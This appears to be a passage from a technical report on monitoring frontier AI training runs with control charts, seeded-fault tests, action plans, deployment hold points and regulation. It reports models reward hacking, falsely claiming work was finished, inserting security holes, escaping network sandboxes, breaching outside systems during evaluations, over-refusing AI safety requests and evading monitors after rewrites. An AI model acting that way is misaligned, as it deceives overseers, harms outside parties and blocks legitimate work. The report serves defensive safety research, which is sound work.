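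The smaller Opus 4.6 error affected 0.01% of episodes, so reading samples would probably have missed it. A sample of 100 episodes has only a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. Redwood's second check can run automatically on that many. It changes only the reasoning in an episode and runs the reward code again. If the reward changes by more than it does when an unchanged episode is rescored, the reward code has access to the reasoning.

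This check can miss a grader that sees the reasoning but rarely reacts to it. A proposed stricter version would put a random string of characters in the reasoning and search everything the reward code receives for it. Finding the string would prove that the reasoning has leaked, whatever the grader does with it. The developer of the example run could test all 256 environments this way before training and again after any change to the software. If 8% of them were faulty, about 20 would fail. A commenter on Redwood's article points out that software teams already use automatic tests like this to block faulty code before release.

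The monitor's input also needs checking. Each measurement should include the checkpoint and prompt version used. The transcript monitor in the example run should receive 51,200 episodes per interval. If it receives only 47,100, some environments have probably stopped sending data, which a control chart of the remaining episodes might not show.

### Seeded faults

These checks show whether the monitor receives the right data, but not whether it would find a misaligned model. To check that, the developer can use seeded faults, which are problems deliberately introduced into a test. Anthropic has tried several kinds.

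| What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Datasets known to cause emergent misalignment | Training monitor reliably detected all |
| Realistic reward hacks | Training monitor rated about 90% as severe |
| Detected hacks after one rewrite by Mythos Preview | All still rated severe |
| Detected hacks after up to 50 rewrites with feedback from the monitor | About 60% still rated severe |
| Five staged transcripts mixed into a day of internal use | Four surfaced for researchers |

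The training monitor did not reliably detect some hacks in which the model completed only the graded part of a task, or one in which it stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. These misses are more useful than the percentages because a developer who knows about them can add a different check for those cases. The rewriting results show how much less a monitor can detect when a model repeatedly adapts to it. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because Anthropic does not train against this monitor.

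The staged transcripts tested a later part of the system, in which software discards 95% of the first monitor's flags before people see any. In real use, the first monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the later filters kept those flags from reaching researchers. A developer who tested only the first monitor would have counted both incidents as detected.

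Anthropic has also deliberately built misaligned models to test its audits, which examine a model's behaviour before release. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to undermine the company and did not flag two benign ones. In the most recent exercise, the audit missed a model that introduced bugs into code only after repeated use with the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring of the model in use detected this behaviour, and its training monitor flagged the data that had produced it. The three methods missed different things, which is a good reason to use all of them.

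None of these exercises tested a chart of internal signals during a training run. A proposed test for the example run would train ten short branches from one checkpoint. Someone outside the monitoring team would choose five and open a loophole in their coding tasks at a step unknown to the team. The team would treat every alarm as real and record when it came, what they thought had caused it and how they responded. The five healthy branches matter as much as the others, because without them a team could score perfectly by raising an alarm every time. The branches should use the real run's training method, since the seven-trait monitor missed far more of the dangerous checkpoints when the training method changed. The developer should keep all the models trained with the loophole away from the main run.

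These branches would need as much compute as the whole example run if they were as long as the pilot runs proposed earlier. Adding an artificial shift to stored signals takes almost no compute, but it tests only the charts and the people who respond to them.

If the team finds all five faults, the true detection rate for faults of that kind could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is at least 95%, the team would have to detect 59 out of 59 faults.

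A detection rate also applies only to faults similar to the seeded ones, and people can seed only what they can imagine and produce. For example, a model that became deceptive by accident might be quite different internally from one trained to deceive. The developer can partly correct for this by recording real faults found by other means and replaying them through the monitor. Password guessing on the simulated computers would be a good first entry.

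### Which signals to hold back

Once a monitor works, the developer will be tempted to train against it, for example by adding a reward for keeping the honesty signal up when it falls. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, on thezvi's blog, argues that developers should train only on a model's output, never on how the model reached that output or on the technique they use to examine it, because such training teaches the model to defeat the technique. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less strict and recommends that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train written reasoning to "look nice".

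*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for more openness to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, since this can help produce good behaviour. It concedes that such training also partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour. The argument is strongest when the developer does not need the measure to detect anything else.

Banning training against the monitor would not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that written reasoning can become misleading even when the reward depends only on the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, and training then reinforces both. The paper proposes two ways to reduce these effects.

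The developer can also optimise against a monitor without putting it in the reward, for example by trying ten remedies for a falling honesty signal and keeping the one with the best reading. If the remedies' true effects and the errors in the readings vary equally, that remedy will look about 2.2 standard deviations better than the average remedy but will actually be only about 1.1 better.

Anthropic tries to limit this by treating its training monitors, audits and monitoring of deployed models like a test set in machine learning. When one of them finds a problem, researchers build a small separate test that reproduces it, compare remedies on that test, and take the training data for the remedy from a third source. For example, after models began refusing too many requests about AI safety research, researchers traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets and corrected it without training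 on AI safety research.

This arrangement suits the example run better than either banning action on alarms or using the signals freely in training. The developer should keep activations and written reasoning out of the reward, because it can usually train directly against a behaviour that a monitor exposes, while a monitor that is no longer reliable may be hard to replace. The developer can still respond to an alarm by repairing the environment or correcting the data. Industrial plants similarly give the emergency shutdown system its own sensors, separate from those the controllers use.

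Held-back signals also have to differ enough from the ones in use. Training on four of the seven traits and holding back the other three would offer little protection, because the seven tended to move together. Dictionary features or a transcript classifier would be safer to hold back, though they could share some weaknesses with the signals in use.

The developer should chart the two groups together. In Google's run, suspicious wording fell while signs of cheating in the solutions rose. If the two had risen and fallen together in healthy runs, a $T^2$ or SPE chart that included both could have flagged the change.

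## From an alarm to a deployment decision

An alarm is useful only if someone knows what to do next. Factories write the steps in advance in an out-of-control action plan, which explains how to diagnose a signal on a control chart, fix the problem and return to normal operation.

### The out-of-control action plan

Università Parthenope's *Out of Control Action Plan*, a set of Italian course notes, describes the plan as a flow chart that starts with the signal and continues with a numbered list of possible causes, each paired with the action that removes it. 6Sigma.us' *Out of Control Action Plan (OCAP)*, a training company's guide, also includes containment, which means limiting the damage while people look for the cause.

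Engineers build the list of causes from past signals. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with 25 groups of five electrical coils, in which four groups produced signals. Investigators traced one signal to a new supplier's poor material, one to an oven that was too hot and one to the wrong die. Operators following the resulting plan check the supplier, the die and the oven. Nobody found a cause for the fourth signal, so a good plan also needs an instruction for unexplained alarms.

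The Italian notes allow the causes to be ordered by likelihood or by ease of checking, but the search is fastest on average when causes are ranked by their probability divided by the time needed to check them, highest first. Suppose a change in the data has a 50% chance of being the cause and takes four hours to check, while a software fault has a 20% chance and takes 15 minutes. If the search ends once the cause is found, checking the data first takes 4.1 hours on average and checking the software first takes 3.5.

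*Using Failure Modes and Effects Analysis as a Problem-Solving Guideline* (Appollis, van Dyk and Matope, 2020) describes a South African chemical company's plan for responding to signals. The operator who sees a signal starts by working through a prepared table of failures, causes and remedies. If that fails, management takes over or assigns the problem to a team from several departments. The operator also reports anything missing from the table so that the table can be corrected. The company reduced the variation in its process by 63%, but we can't tell from a single plant how much of that came from the plan.

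The table scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. This is a poor way to rank rare disasters. A failure that endangers people without warning, happens less than once in five years and cannot be detected scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. A minor defect that appears twice a week and shows up on a control chart scores 4 × 9 × 6 = 216. An AI developer should rank possible causes by severity first.

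### An action plan for a training run

The following plan is a proposal. It puts containment early because the first containment measures take only minutes.

1. **Confirm the reading.** The person on call recomputes the signals from the saved checkpoint and runs the monitoring code on the starting checkpoint, whose correct values are known.
2. **Contain the problem.** They mark the last checkpoint from before the change so that the software does not delete it, and they block later checkpoints from internal use.
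3. **Rule out pipeline faults.** They look for recent changes in the data, software and learning rate, missing episodes, and written reasoning that has leaked into the reward code.
4. **Run targeted behavioural tests.** The signals that moved determine which tests to run. The tests cover both the latest checkpoint and the one from before the change.
5. **Compare checkpoints.** If behaviour has changed, the team tests the checkpoints in between to find out when, and reads transcripts from that period.
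6. **Decide.** The team continues the run, rolls back to an earlier checkpoint or stops.

When an alarm is traced to a pipeline fault, the model may be fine, for example if the monitor loaded the wrong prompts. But if the fault may have changed the model, as when the reward code could read the model's reasoning, the behavioural tests still have to follow.

The developer should write the rules for the last step before the run begins. The run continues if the tests show no increase in harmful behaviour. If they show an increase, the developer rolls the run back to a clean checkpoint, or stops it if there is none. The developer also stops the run if the problem returns after a rollback and nobody can explain why. An unexplained alarm stays open even if the run continues, and the people who decide on deployment have to consider it.

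### A complete design for the example run

The design in the table is also a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. Five signals show that the model has changed, five trait directions suggest what has changed, and one signal comes from transcripts. The last signal is a residual, which covers changes that nobody named.

| Signal | Reason for inclusion | How often it is read | Reference data | Chart or limit | Who responds |
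|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (logarithm) | Unstable updates | Every step, averaged over 50 | Run | T², MEWMA | Training engineer |
| Output entropy | Loss of variety in answers | Every step, averaged over 50 | Run | T², MEWMA | Training engineer |
| Mean reward | Shows whether other signals move with success | Every step, averaged over 50 | Run | T², MEWMA | Training engineer |
| KL divergence on neutral prompts | Change outside the training task | Every 50 steps | Run | T², MEWMA | Training engineer |
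| Geometric drift (1 − CKA) | Internal change that outputs may not show | Every 50 steps | Run | T², MEWMA | Training engineer |
| Honesty direction | Possible deception | Every 50 steps | Run and fixed | T², MEWMA, fixed limit | Safety researcher |
| Harmlessness direction | Possible willingness to cause harm | Every 50 steps | Run and fixed | T², MEWMA, fixed limit | Safety researcher |
| Corrigibility direction | Possible resistance to correction | Every 50 steps | Run and fixed | T², MEWMA, fixed limit | Safety researcher |
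| Power-seeking direction | Rose with misalignment in fine-tuning tests | Every 50 steps | Run and fixed | T², MEWMA, fixed limit | Safety researcher |
| Sycophancy direction | Graders may reward flattery | Every 50 steps | Run and fixed | T², MEWMA, fixed limit | Safety researcher |
| Share of episodes with rewarded cheating | Rare acts that averages hide | Every episode, totalled over 50 steps | Run, and each environment's own record | T², MEWMA, count per environment | Environment engineer |
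| Drift outside the five trait directions | Large changes that nobody named | Every 50 steps | Run | T², MEWMA | Safety researcher |

One person on call receives every alarm, confirms the reading, and passes the alarm to the person responsible for the signal that contributed most to it. The developer has to replace the job titles in the table with names on a rota.

The run reference starts with the ten pilot branches proposed earlier, which cover the first 2,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps after that, the team runs behavioural tests. If the model passes, the latest 40 measurements become the new reference for the signals' expected values. Healthy learning since the reference was last updated will look like a deviation, so the developer has to widen the limits until replays of healthy runs give the intended false-alarm rate. The fixed limits on the five trait directions are meant to catch slow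 harm that the tests miss, because they apply to movement measured from a checkpoint saved before any of the later training stages.

A developer who trains several models from the same starting checkpoint could save most of the compute used for pilot branches by reusing signals from an earlier healthy run, as long as the training recipe had not changed much.

To compute the residual, let $\Delta$ be the change in the mean activation since the start of the run, and put the five trait directions in the columns of a matrix $D$. The residual is

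$$r = \lVert \Delta - D(D^{\mathsf T}D)^{-1}D^{\mathsf T}\Delta \rVert.$$

The middle term is the part of the change that the five directions together account for, even when they overlap. If the total drift is 10 units and that part is 3, the residual is $\sqrt{100-9}$, or about 9.5. Because thousands of other dimensions remain, the residual will usually be close to the total drift. It can reveal a large change outside those directions but probably not a small one, so the team also compares dictionary features every 2,000 steps. If the pilot branches show that the residual and geometric drift always move together, the developer should drop one of them.

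Under the alarm budget worked out earlier, the two charts and the environment counts give about 1.8 false alarms per run. The maximum is two, so the fixed limits can add very few and must be set well beyond anything seen in healthy runs.

### A fictional alarm

At step 12,400, the MEWMA statistic reaches 34, above the limit of 31 set from healthy runs. The $T^2$ statistic is 14, which is below its own limit. Leaving out the honesty direction lowers the MEWMA statistic to 19, and leaving out any other signal lowers it by much less. The environment counts are normal.

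The person on call recomputes the signals from the checkpoint at step 12,400 and gets the same values. Recomputing them from the starting checkpoint also gives the recorded values, so the monitor appears to be working. The only recent change in the log is that the team added 16 coding environments at step 11,600. The person on call permanently saves the checkpoint from that step, which the software would otherwise have deleted after another 1,200 steps, or about 29 hours.

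The safety researcher then gives both checkpoints 400 coding tasks that did not appear in training and checks whether the model's final reports are true. The earlier checkpoint produces 8 false reports (2.0%) and the later one produces 30 (7.5%), a rise of 5.5 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 8.4. With only 72 tasks, the test would have found about one false report from the earlier checkpoint and five from the later one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

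The checkpoint at step 12,000 gives 14 false reports, so the rise began after the new environments were added. The researcher reads 50 transcripts from those environments. In 31 of them, the model wrote only the part of the program that the grader checks, then reported that the whole program was finished. The cheating classifier had missed this. Anthropic's training monitor had a similar weakness when tested with seeded faults.

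The rule written before the run requires a rollback if the rate of harmful behaviour has at least doubled and the interval excludes zero. Twelve hours after the alarm, the team rolls back from step 12,900 to step 11,600, discarding 1,300 steps, or 6.5% of the run. It corrects the graders in the new environments and resumes training, without adding the honesty signal to the reward. The team also adds the fault to its list of known causes and keeps the affected measurements out of the reference data.

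If the later checkpoint had given 12 false reports instead of 30, the interval would have been about −1.2 to 3.2 points. Training would have continued with the alarm still open, and the team would have repeated the test with more tasks.

The team did not pause the run during its investigation, and pausing would not have saved any compute in this case. A pause at step 12,400 would have wasted 800 steps of training and 12 idle hours, the same total that continuing wasted. If the alarm had been false, pausing would have wasted those 12 hours, while continuing would have wasted nothing.

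An alarm can justify a pause because training itself can be dangerous. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the access only to download data that gave it a shortcut in its task. At that success rate, the example run would have about five escapes between measurements. An alarm about such escapes should pause the affected environments immediately.

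This example is simpler than most real alarms would be, because the fault was real, the cause was in the log and the targeted test found it.

### Hold points before internal use and release

A single alarm may lead only to a rollback, but all alarms matter in deciding who may use the model. The proposed design has four hold points, which are stages the model may not pass until specified checks are complete and open alarms are resolved.

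| Hold point | What must be complete | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before tests involving hacking or network access | Proof that the test computers are isolated | Head of security |
| Before internal use with tools | A review of all alarms, short behavioural tests and long trial tasks on isolated computers | Head of safety |
| Before use by outside testers | A review of incidents from monitored internal use | Head of safety and head of security |
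| Before public release | Full evaluations, an outside review and the results of seeded-fault tests | A senior executive who does not run research or products |

An unexplained alarm counts as resolved when the person making the deployment decision has read the evidence and recorded why the model may proceed. Requiring people to explain every alarm would encourage them to invent explanations.

Internal use needs its own hold point because it often starts weeks or months before release, and employees may give the model access to code, passwords and computing jobs. Tests can also cause harm. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which an outside partner's software left the models connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious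 incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced a hold point of this kind for Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Anthropic had previously allowed internal use of a new model as soon as it appeared ready in tests during training. For Mythos Preview, it kept the first usable version out of internal tools such as its coding agent for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers.

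Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour, along with a version of the model whose internal representation of being tested had been suppressed
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards or was deliberately underperforming
- a replay of a week of real requests to internal coding agents
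- a review of recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's encryption keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block.

The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended internal use. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes falsely claimed to have completed steps or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

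The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only during monitored internal use. Anthropic says this was partly because the automated auditor had trouble imitating very long tasks, the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work, and the 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures. The worst behaviours were also rare. For example, when asked to find security holes, early versions occasionally inserted holes into the software and presented them as if they were already there. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.0002% of responses. At that rate, a review would need to cover at least 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of finding a case.

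Anthropic's risk report quotes the system card's admission that the company was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first allowed internal use. Monitoring during training had given some warning by showing loosely similar kinds of reward hacking, but it was unclear how they would carry over to real work. Under the proposed design, those findings would have been open alarms at the hold point. Reviewers might then have required longer tests or narrower permissions, though they could not have predicted from the alarms what was going to happen.

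Passing a behavioural test is also weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic later examined Mythos Preview's activations and found signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested.

The company considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, rehearsing it on earlier versions and running more tests inside the real tools.

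### What the rules require during training

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed requirements. Developers can voluntarily follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they assumed it would affect about 5 to 15 companies.

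Developers who sign the Code commit to running lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, including during training. They choose these points themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development, and justify their choice. They must do a full risk assessment at least before they put the model on the market. They may proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. Loss of control, including through misalignment or deception, is one of four risks that every signatory has to assess.

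The Code does not require developers to monitor internal signals during training. The nearest provision is that evaluation teams should have access to activations and gradients "as appropriate". But the Code's list of trigger points is open-ended, so a developer could include an alarm from an internal monitor. Signatories commit to following the framework they write, so a signatory that included the alarm would have to run an evaluation when it went off.

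The choice of trigger points can determine whether any evaluation happens during a run. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes wording, absent from the final Code, that suggested an evaluation after every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute. If pretraining had used most of a model's compute, the whole example run might pass without reaching such a point. A full evaluation is also slow. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, which is longer than the example run's 20 calendar days.

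California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their framework must cover that risk too, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. These duties bring internal use under regulation, but they do not include monitoring internal signals. A 20-day run could also begin and end between two summaries.

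Company frameworks set further conditions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and calls the policy a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on risk reports, outside review and governance.

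Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as in place in November 2025. It is unclear whether the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic require developers to monitor internal signals during training. Anthropic monitors training transcripts and examines activations in practice, but a company can stop a practice more easily than it can drop a published requirement.

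### Binding thresholds or judgment

The case for binding thresholds is that people under pressure can nearly always find an innocent explanation for an alarm. By the time a large model is nearly ready, the company may have announced a date, promised customers access and spent most of the budget. Most alarms are false, so a manager who dismisses every one will usually be right and may gain a reputation for good judgment. The refinery at Milford Haven kept a unit running when it should have been shut down, and an AI company has similar reasons to keep training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that criteria set in advance prevent companies from adjusting how much risk they will accept just before a deployment decision.

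A threshold that a company sets for itself offers limited protection because the company can change it. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Some revisions are improvements, but a developer should not be able to revise a limit while a model that has crossed it is waiting for release.

The first reason to use judgment instead of an automatic rule is that false alarms would interrupt healthy runs. With 1.8 false alarms per run on average, abandoning a run at any alarm would end about 83% of healthy runs, if false alarms occur independently. Pausing training for 24 hours at each alarm would add an average of about 1.8 days to a 20-day run, or 9%. Developers would probably respond by loosening the limits until the alarms stopped, which would also hide real faults.

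Thresholds also cover only what someone thought to measure. Before the four security incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its audits before release gave no warning, so no threshold on their results would have helped. The company later found examples of the same biased reasoning in reinforcement-learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, so a control chart of it would have stayed flat. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, even with much more time than a team has during a run.

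Binding rules therefore suit the response to an alarm better than the final decision. An alarm should automatically save the checkpoint, block wider use and start the tests, because these steps cause little disruption even when the alarm is false. Test results beyond a limit set in advance should require a rollback or a halt unless someone with authority overrides the rule. Diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do about unanticipated harms require judgment.

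The person who can override the rule should not also be responsible for shipping the model. The EU Code recommends a similar separation. Companies can partly meet its requirement for clear responsibilities by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. In the example run, that executive would have to record the reason for each override before training resumed, and outside reviewers would see the record before the model's public release. A long series of overrides would show that the limits were badly set or that the company was ignoring them.
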